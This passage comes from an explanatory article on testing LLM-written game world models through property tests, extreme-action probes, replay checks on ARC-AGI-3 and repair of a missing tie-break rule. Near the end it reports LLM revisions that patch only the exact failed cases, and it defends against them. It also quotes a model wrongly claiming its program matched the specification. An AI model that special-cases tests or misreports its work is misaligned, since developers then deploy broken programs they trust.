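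The developer can also measure play in the real game, as Aguilar Martín recommends. This needs no copy of the rules, because the real game determines who wins. Fifty games against random moves would usually have been enough to tell the losing batch of Hand of war programs from the winning one. Smaller faults take more games to detect. The missing tie-break lowered the score by 0.09 points per game, which takes a few hundred games to establish, and the developer still would not know which rule was missing.

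### Properties that must always hold

Property-based testing checks facts that hold in every position of a game. In Hand of war, for example, there are always sixteen cards, and a finished game has no legal moves. A developer can write these facts as properties and have a tool look for violations in thousands of random positions. The method needs no recorded answers, so it can cover positions that no recorded game reached.

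Symmetries are useful properties to test. In Connect Four, mirroring the board and the move should mirror the result. If an LLM wrote separate code for each column and made a mistake in one, this check could find the mistake even if nobody played in that column in the recorded games.

A wrong rule can still satisfy every property on the list. For example, the three-card program in which the king always wins never loses a card, always ends the game, and pays one player what the other loses. When Serapio and colleagues tested GPT-4o's programs for gin rummy, they did well on general properties but failed every scenario based on the actual rules. Aguilar Martín adds that randomly generated inputs seldom include rare cases unless the developer biases the generator towards them.

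Bai and Xiong measured how much a gap in the list can matter. In PushT, one of their tasks, a planner moves a disc to push a T-shaped block into a target position. An LLM wrote the code for contact between objects and revised it until it passed tests of physical properties in invented scenes. One test checked that the disc never ends up inside the block, and another checked that an off-centre push turns the block in the right direction.

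| What the planner used | Success at PushT |
|---|---|
| Contact code that passed seven tests | 53% |
| Contact code that passed nine tests | 83% |
| The same, plus the disc's own motion worked out from the recorded data | 92% |
| The true simulator | 97% |

The code that passed seven tests rotated the block around the wrong point and ignored some pushes. Each of the two extra tests targets one of these bugs. Bai and Xiong only noticed that these tests were missing when they investigated why planning had failed. However, both tests check general facts about solid objects that someone could have listed at the start.

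Testing the parts separately doesn't guarantee that they work together. The LLM also wrote code for walls, jointed arms and gripping, which passed its own tests. Adding it lowered success at PushT from 92% to 80%, and the average over four tasks from 92% to 88%. The new code contained unknown constants, such as the position of a wall, that had to be fitted to the recorded data. In one task, only 21 of 892 recorded steps involved contact with a wall, so the fitted wall was wrong and the programs still let the agent pass through it.

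### Pushing the program to its limits

Extreme actions can reveal errors that hardly affect ordinary accuracy. In Bai and Xiong's study, the elbow of the two-jointed robot arm can't bend more than about 160 degrees in either direction. Two of the LLM's programs had the same law of motion and nearly the same constants, but only one stopped the elbow at its limit. The planner chose angles the real arm couldn't reach when it used the other program.

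The recorded data contained 25 steps in which the elbow was pressing against its limit, too few to affect the held-out error much. The program with the lowest held-out error on this task succeeded 77% of the time, while programs with a higher error succeeded 98% of the time or more. Held-out error distinguished broken programs from working ones but was of little use for ranking the working ones.

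Bai and Xiong tested each program by starting it from 40 recorded states and applying the most extreme action for ten steps. The programs that kept the elbow within its limit all had success rates between 98% and 100%, while those that let it go past the limit had rates between 77% and 86%.

People can test for a limit only if they know it exists. Bai and Xiong also found a way to detect limits automatically, by looking for steps near the edge of a variable's recorded range where the variable moved much less than the action should have moved it. This works only if the recorded data reach the limit at least a few times.

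In a board game, the equivalent is to play up to the move limit, empty the deck or raise as often as the rules allow. In the real chess-like game, two cooperating players could capture one piece and then move back and forth until move 100. The program without the tie-break predicts a draw, but the real game declares a winner, so one scripted game exposes the missing rule. To try this, the developer only needs to suspect that something might happen at move 100.

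Scoring rare situations separately also reveals errors that an average over all situations could hide. In PushT, 87% of the recorded contacts in the held-out data were on the same bar of the T, but the planner must push on the other faces to turn the block. When Bai and Xiong gave each face equal weight in the feedback and in choosing between revised programs, average success rose from 46% to 80%. However, across eight PushT programs, the ordinary pooled error predicted planning success slightly better than the balanced error did.

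### Setting candidate programs against each other

A developer who has several programs for the same game can compare them by having planners that use them compete. Lehrach and colleagues do this for games with hidden information to discard the worst of five programs. Two of the five serve as stand-ins for the real game. With each stand-in, every planner plays every planner 50 times, for a total of 2,500 games. If either player crashes or tries an illegal move, both lose.

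The matches are played by the stand-in's rules, including its mistakes. If the stand-in leaves out a legal move, a planner with the correct rules can lose for playing that move, and the system may discard the better program. The selection also let through some very poor programs, including the Hand of war programs that later lost to random moves and the failed gin rummy programs.

Comparing what the programs predict can be more informative than comparing who wins. Wherever two programs predict different results for the same move, at least one of them is wrong, and playing the move in the real game can show which. These disagreements give the developer a list of situations to test, even without a trusted copy of the rules. In OpenWorld's small test world, an agent that chose its actions this way found the right rules sooner than one that chose at random.

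Bai and Xiong had less success with the idea. They generated 200 short experiments, ran the five on which their candidate programs disagreed most, and kept the program whose predictions came closest. They compared this method with choosing the program with the lowest held-out error. In 24 comparisons, the two methods picked the same program nine times. In the other 15, the program chosen by experiment led to better planning six times, worse planning six times, and equally good planning three times. Bai and Xiong conclude that five short experiments are too noisy to separate the candidates. The method should work better for board games, where a single wrong prediction is enough to reject a program.

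Comparing predictions, like running matches, can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share, such as a tie-break missing from the written rules.

### Proving that the program meets a specification

A formal proof covers every input. The developer writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and software such as Lean or Dafny checks a proof that the code meets it. An LLM can write both the code and the proof, and a faulty proof does no harm because the checker rejects it.

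For an inference function, the specification might require that after any sequence of legal moves, the list of possible hidden states includes the true one. Beacon's faulty function violates this requirement in the final round, so no valid proof that it meets the specification could exist, however rarely random games reach that round. Aguilar Martín points out that a sampling test takes less work than a proof but does not cover every sequence.

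A proof that a program satisfies its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Suppose a developer working from incomplete rules writes a specification for the three-card game that requires the higher card always to win. An LLM could prove that the program with the invincible king satisfies this specification, but the program would still be wrong whenever a jack meets a king.

Mistakes in instructions are easy to make and hard to recognise. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the inference functions that LLMs wrote for three games kept crashing because the instructions used the name `observation` both for a function and for one of the inputs. The LLMs seemed to be at fault at first, but renaming the input ended the crashes in all three games.

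A complete specification of a board game is also likely to be about as long as the program, and just as easy to get wrong. Proof is more useful for short statements that don't depend on the details of the rules, such as "no card ever disappears" or "no legal move crashes the program". If the specification contains detailed rules, the developer should test it against the recorded games too, because a specification that contradicts an accurate record is wrong, whatever has been proved from it.

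### What exact replay added in ARC-AGI-3

The checks so far look for errors, but a developer also wants to know whether checking improves play. In July 2026, Rodionov compared four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. All four could write and run code. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game, and the second also had to maintain a program. The third was regularly prompted to simplify its program, and the fourth also received tools for checking the program against everything the agent had seen.

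The main checking tool replays every recorded attempt in the program. After each action, the predicted 64×64 grid must match the recorded one in every cell. Another tool checks that the agent's planner can solve the completed levels inside the program. The agent had instructions to run these tools after each change, but nothing forced it to.

The score rises with the number of levels completed and falls when the agent needs more actions than people did on their first attempt. The maximum is 100.

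| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with the checks came first in all four rows, but its lead over the next best ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 points. It also used the most computation, measured by a weighted count of tokens: 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the version with only a description. A stronger model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than the choice of version.

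Each version played each game only once per row, so luck could explain the smaller leads. In the last row, the version with the checks scored 4.8 on a game where two other versions scored 91 and 100. A perfect run on that game would have raised its average by 3.8 points, more than twice its lead.

The design also doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The fourth version received templates and a fixed program structure along with the checking tools, and any of these might have helped. No version had the checks without the simplification prompts.

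Rodionov then ran updated forms of the first and fourth versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the version with checks scored 99.0 and completed all 183 levels, while the version with only a description scored 92.3 and left five levels unsolved. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with scores of 98.8 and 96.0. The checks roughly tripled the computation at both settings. The games were public before the model came out, so it may have seen them in training, and the scores may not carry over to new games. On the public games, though, a strong enough model could complete every level without the replay checks, which helped it play more efficiently.

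### Checking predictions during play

A program can also be checked while a planner is using it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a tool for this, given to an earlier version of the agent. The tool takes a planned series of actions, predicts the grid after each one, performs the action in the real game and compares the result with the prediction. If a single cell differs, it stops and saves the mismatch for the agent to study. If the second of ten planned actions goes wrong, the agent doesn't take the other eight, since the plan no longer fits the game.

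The agent was told to use the tool as early as possible, but it could bypass the tool by sending actions straight to the game. It scored 58.1 with GPT-5.5 and 41.3 with GPT-5.4, both at high effort. In the later study, the tool was still available but the instructions no longer mentioned it. The version with replay checks scored 65.6 and 39.2. The two agents differed in other ways too, so these scores don't show whether the tool helped.

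Exact comparison works only when the program can predict exactly what comes next. In games with an opponent or dice, the developer can instead check whether the program allows what happened. If the real game accepts an opponent's move that the program classifies as illegal, either one of the program's rules or its record of the position is wrong.

Lehrach and colleagues use a check of this kind for hidden information. Before each search, the system calls the inference function to get a history, replays it in the program, and compares the final observation with the player's current one. If they differ or the code crashes, it tries again, up to ten attempts in total. If each guess independently has a one-in-three chance of failing, all ten fail in only one position out of 59,049 on average. But if a third of the positions make every guess fail, retrying doesn't help in those positions.

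This check does not use the player's earlier observations, so it can accept a history that contradicts one of them. The system already has the full record, so comparing all the observations would take only a few more lines of code.

If the search itself fails, the system guesses a state and plays a random move from the program's list of legal moves. That list comes from the same program that has just failed, so the move may be illegal in the real game. The gin rummy planner had this fallback and still forfeited most of its games against the planner with the true rules. Aguilar Martín's planner has a similar fallback for inference functions that crash or return nothing. Beacon's faulty function returns a wrong answer in the right format, so it doesn't trigger the fallback and the planner uses the answer.

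### When the first mistake is costly

Comparing a prediction with the outcome can prevent a second mistake, but not the first. In Beacon, the faulty function is right for all sixteen moves and its first wrong answer decides the game, so the comparison reveals the missing tie-break only when the game is over. In the matches run by Lehrach and colleagues, players couldn't see which moves were legal, and a single illegal move lost the game. Where the real environment provides a list of legal actions, the planner should check its choice against that list before it acts.

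These comparisons also cover only the actions the planner takes, so they never test a good move that the program wrongly rates as a loss.

A developer can reduce the damage from errors the tests missed by first using the program where mistakes do little harm, such as in practice games or for actions that can be undone, and by having a person approve irreversible steps. The developer can also log which lines of the program ran during the tests. If the prediction for a planned action depends on a line that never ran, that prediction is untested, and the planner can choose a safer action or stop. The log can't be used to detect a missing rule, because a missing rule has no lines.

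## Whether failed tests can teach the model a missing rule

When a better check exposes an error, the obvious next step is to show the LLM the failed cases and ask it to revise the code. Refinement routinely does this for ordinary mistakes. Revision is harder when the written description omits a rule, because the LLM has to work out the rule from the failures.

Aguilar Martín tested this with the chess-like game by giving the LLM rules that left out the tie-break, which gives the win to the player with more pieces after 100 moves. The table shows what else the LLM received and how the resulting program did. The last column is the average score of a planner using that program against a planner using the true rules, where 0.50 is an even match.

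| What the LLM received | Tie-break examples | Accuracy on its tests | Rule in the program? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0 | 1.000 | No | 0.28 |
| Games from skilled play as well | About 2 | 0.9996 | No | 0.28 |
| Repeated aggregation (DAgger) | 3 to 11 | 0.994–0.997 | No | 0.28–0.42 |
| Constructed positions, GPT-5.4 mini | 120 | 0.916 | No | 0.35 |
| Constructed positions, GPT-5.4 | 120 | 0.004 | No | 0.05 |
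| Positions from real games, GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 0.959 | No | 0.35 |
| Positions from real games, GPT-5.4 | 54 | 0.959 | No | 0.42 |
| Complete rules and constructed positions | 120 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.53 |

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, comes from imitation learning. A learner's mistakes lead it into situations that its training data lack, so DAgger lets the learner act, labels the situations it reaches with the right answers, adds them to all the earlier data and trains it again. Here, a planner played with the faulty program, and the true rules supplied the correct result of each move. The record grew to 3, 5 and then 11 tie-break examples over three rounds, but no round produced the rule. (In one of them the program broke down completely and got every test wrong.)

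Each row is based on only one program per model or round and 30 or 40 games, so the scores are rough. The 95% interval for 0.28 runs from 0.16 to 0.43, so GPT-5.4's 0.42 may not be a real improvement. The column on the rule is more reliable because Aguilar Martín filled it in by reading the code.

The accuracy figures suggest that the LLM usually got everything else right. Forty random games contain about 1,280 moves. If the record consisted of those moves and the 54 real positions, a program that failed only the 54 positions would score 0.960, almost exactly what both models scored. GPT-5.4 mini's 0.916 on the constructed positions is also consistent with this.

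Aguilar Martín blames GPT-5.4's collapse to 0.004 on the constructed positions, which can't arise in real play. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 mini also had 120 such positions and kept the rest of its program intact. With the complete rules, the constructed positions did no harm, and GPT-5.4 mini's first draft passed every test.

### A larger trial and a flaw in the feedback

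Aguilar Martín then ran a larger trial with 120 programs, half written by each model. Each program started from 40, 120 or 200 random games, and each revision used a fresh batch of the same size. With batches of 200, a program could go through 1,400 games, and the tie-break would decide about 35 of them. None of the 120 programs included the rule.

Nine of the 40 programs with batches of 120 games still reached a full score. A batch of that size has a 4.6% chance of containing no game decided by the tie-break, but refinement stops at the first batch the program passes. Over seven batches, the chance that at least one contains no such game is 28%.

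The trial was also seriously flawed because the system told the LLM that some predictions were wrong but hardly ever showed it the right answers. It cut each error message off at 200 characters and never included the expected values. The opening prompt showed only the first 30 recorded steps, while the tie-break applies at move 100.

Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and wrote 12 more programs, six with each model, using batches of 200 games. The messages now showed, for example, that the program gave both players 0 where the record gave one player 1 and the other −1. All 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine stalled at an accuracy of about 0.999 with only the tie-break cases wrong, and the other three ended between 0.11 and 0.59. With 12 failures in 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, but the missing values are unlikely to explain the whole result. The same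 flaw in the messages may have affected the programs in the table.

Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, also left the rule out in all three of its trials, and Claude Sonnet left it out in both of its trials, which allowed only one or two revisions. In one of them, Claude considered the mismatched positions and concluded that calling the game a draw "already matched the specification".

### Systems that learn rules from play

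Other systems do learn rules that nobody has written down. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent gets no rules. GPT-5.4, which never found the tie-break, completed 138 of the 183 public levels in the best of Rodionov's runs with it. An agent can complete a level without a perfect model of it, but it can hardly complete that many without working out some rules.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent for these games that is built around failed predictions. The agent keeps notes in ordinary language, a table of what each action has done to each type of object, and a Python program. Like Rodionov's earlier tool for checking plans, it compares every prediction with what happened and drops the plan at the first mismatch. It may then collect a few related failures before an LLM revises the program, and the new version must reproduce the whole record.

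The table of effects helps the agent find conditions it has overlooked. Suppose the player tried to move right ten times, moving six times and staying put the other four. The games involve no chance, so something the agent hasn't taken into account must explain the difference. If the agent groups the cases by whether there was a wall on the right, each group has only one outcome. OPINE-World scores the uncertainty of a group as 1 − *s*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of observations and *s* counts the most common result. The two groups score 0.14 and 0.20, while all ten cases together would score 0.45. The agent then uses its actions to test effects that are still uncertain.

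With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. The same model without the system scored 1.5. Without the table of effects, OPINE-World scored 58.2 and completed 12 games. Courtis and colleagues looked more closely at nine games in which the versions with and without the table completed different numbers of levels.

| | With the table of effects | Without it |
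|---|---|---|
| Different effects observed | 920 | 449 |
| Share of those effects that the program models | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Repeated action sequences | 6.0% | 14.4% |

The version without the table failed mainly because it observed fewer effects. It put nearly all the effects it did observe into its program, whereas the LLMs in Aguilar Martín's trials didn't put the tie-break into theirs.

Two earlier systems build the model out of many small rules, so that a new observation can add a rule without a rewrite of the whole program. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had an LLM write hundreds of short programs from less than a minute of play in an Atari game. Each program covers one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. The model combines their predictions as

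P(next observation) ∝ *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>*θ*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>*θ*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that program *i* gives to the observation and *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. A program with a weight of zero has no influence, since anything to the power of zero is 1. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable, deletes programs with low weights, and repeats the process as new play comes in.

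In Montezuma's Revenge, this model predicted the whole next observation correctly in 31% of random frames, compared with 10% for a single program written by WorldCoder. WorldCoder's program wrongly let the player fly around the map and fire bullets. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the influence of a faulty part is hard to reduce in a single program. PoE-World's planner collected the key in five of nine attempts, although the recorded play never earned a reward.

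*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a survival game with a lot of randomness. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode played by an LLM that has general knowledge of survival games but not of this one's rules. For every observed change, such as a drop in health, an LLM writes a law with a condition and an effect. OneLife then adjusts the weights of the laws so that wrong ones have little influence.

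OneLife predicted the game better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios that test particular rules. It ranked the true next state first among 7 to 11 candidates only 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing, but it identified the better of two plans in all three planning tests.

OneLife and PoE-World meet a different standard from a code world model that has to pass every test. Most of Aguilar Martín's faulty programs predicted far more accurately than either system, but in much simpler, fully deterministic games. The comparison shows that LLMs can propose useful rules from observations, but it doesn't show that they reliably find every rule.

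### Why the trials failed where these systems succeeded

The best-supported explanation is that the LLM gave the written rules more weight than the records. Claude's remark about the specification suggests that the text called a game that reached move 100 a draw, rather than just omitting the tie-break. If so, the LLM had to contradict an explicit statement to get the tie-break right. ARC-AGI-3 agents, PoE-World and OneLife have no such text. Two other findings fit this explanation. Most of the revised programs were wrong only about the tie-break, and adding one rule to the text fixed the program.

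One result is evidence against this. GPT-5.4 mini also failed on the original chess-like game when it had no rules text to mislead it. But without that text, it had to work out how every piece moves, which is much harder than adding a tie-break to an otherwise correct program.

Choosing experiments matters a great deal in OPINE-World, but the inability to choose them is a poor explanation for the failed repairs. Experiments help an agent find evidence, and the LLMs in the repair trials already had up to 54 real examples of the rule. OneLife also learned its laws from a completed episode, with no chance to run experiments.

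The model's strength probably matters too, as it did in Rodionov's comparison. But weakness alone can't explain the failure, because GPT-5.4 could work out rules in ARC-AGI-3. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that models had some ability to infer rules in text games, but it was uneven, and they could sometimes succeed by retrieving examples they had seen. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, most clearly GPT-5.4 mini.

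ARC-AGI-3 agents also have far more time and better tools than the models in the repair trials. Half of Rodionov's playthroughs took more than four hours, during which the agent could write and run its own analyses. The repair trials mostly allowed a handful of revisions, and never more than 12. Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger models, or agents like these, might find the rule.

Showing the expected values didn't help, but other ways of presenting failures might. OneLife has the LLM propose a law that explains each change, whereas ordinary refinement has it correct the program. In OPINE-World, the agent keeps notes on several possible explanations until it has enough evidence to choose between them. When Courtis and colleagues removed the notes, the agent needed more actions and more revisions per level. Rodionov added a prompt for a struggling agent to consider what its world model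 may be missing, and the score rose from 74.8 to 82.0. That version also had a faster game client, and each score comes from a single run, so the prompt may not have caused the increase.

To distinguish the first explanation from a simple inability to infer the rule, an experiment could give the same model the same 54 examples, with full error messages, and change only the information it gets about the rest of the game.

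| What the LLM is told | If it trusts the text too much | If it can't infer the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A game that reaches move 100 is a draw | Fails | Fails |
| Nothing about move 100 | Should do better | Fails |
| It is a draw, but the records overrule the text | Should do better | Fails |
| No rules text, but a program that is right about everything else | Should do better | Fails |

Repeating this with a current model would measure the effect of model strength. Letting the LLM choose 54 positions to test would show whether experiments add anything when the number of examples stays the same. Until someone runs these tests, excessive trust in the text is the most likely explanation, but it is not established.

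### What to do when a test fails

The developer should first check whether the written rules explain the correct result. If they do, the LLM has made an ordinary coding mistake, and it is sensible to use refinement to fix it. If they don't, the developer should correct the rules and have the LLM write or revise the program from them. Even when nobody knows the missing rule, the LLM can suggest one in words for a person to check against the records. That way, the LLM isn't asked to override the specification silently in code.

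Experiments with ordinary software also support making rules explicit. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), replacing an unstructured description with a detailed specification cut the average number of failed hidden tests from 21.5 to 11.4 out of 33. About a third of the tests still failed, so the corrected program needs testing again.

The new tests should cover the whole program, not just the added rule. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) deleted one of seven rules from a specification for code that reassembles network packets. The share of attacks that succeeded against the resulting programs rose from 2% to 6%, and some of the extra successes involved an attack covered by a different rule that was still in the specification. That attack succeeded in 3 of 42 cases before the deletion and 6 of 39 after. These numbers are small, but they are a reason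 to rerun all the tests when the specification changes.

If several rules would explain the failure, the developer needs more evidence. Suppose a player with two cavalry pieces beats a player with one infantry piece at move 100. The win may go to the player with more pieces or to the player whose pieces are worth more. If one cavalry piece is worth more than two infantry, a game that ends with one cavalry piece against two infantry would show which rule is right. Another hundred random games might not include such an ending.

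The developer should reject the program if its accuracy collapses during repair, or if the same kind of case keeps failing after several revisions. A developer who accepted the 0.999 accuracy that most of Aguilar Martín's reruns reached would have deployed a program without the tie-break. The remaining failures had something in common, and such a pattern is often the best clue to what the specification lacks.

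A revision may also fix only the failed case. The developer can check for this by holding back some of the failures. If the developer shows the LLM 27 of the 54 tie-break positions, a program with the real rule will also get the other 27 right, while a list of special cases won't. When only one failure is available, the developer can make related cases by swapping the two sides or moving a piece that shouldn't affect the result, as long as the real game can supply the right answers.

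Patches are often visible in the code as well. A new branch that contains the exact coordinates of the failed position, or that runs on only one recorded step, probably isn't a general rule. OPINE-World automatically rejects programs that refer to the file of recorded steps, and every few revisions a separate reviewer looks for constants that fit only one layout and for generalisations the evidence doesn't support.

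A temporary patch can be useful because it lets the agent keep working. Rodionov's system allows a program to override details of the picture that the agent can't yet explain, but reports every override as a warning. The agent is supposed to replace these overrides, called "modeling debt" in its instructions, once it finds the rule behind them.
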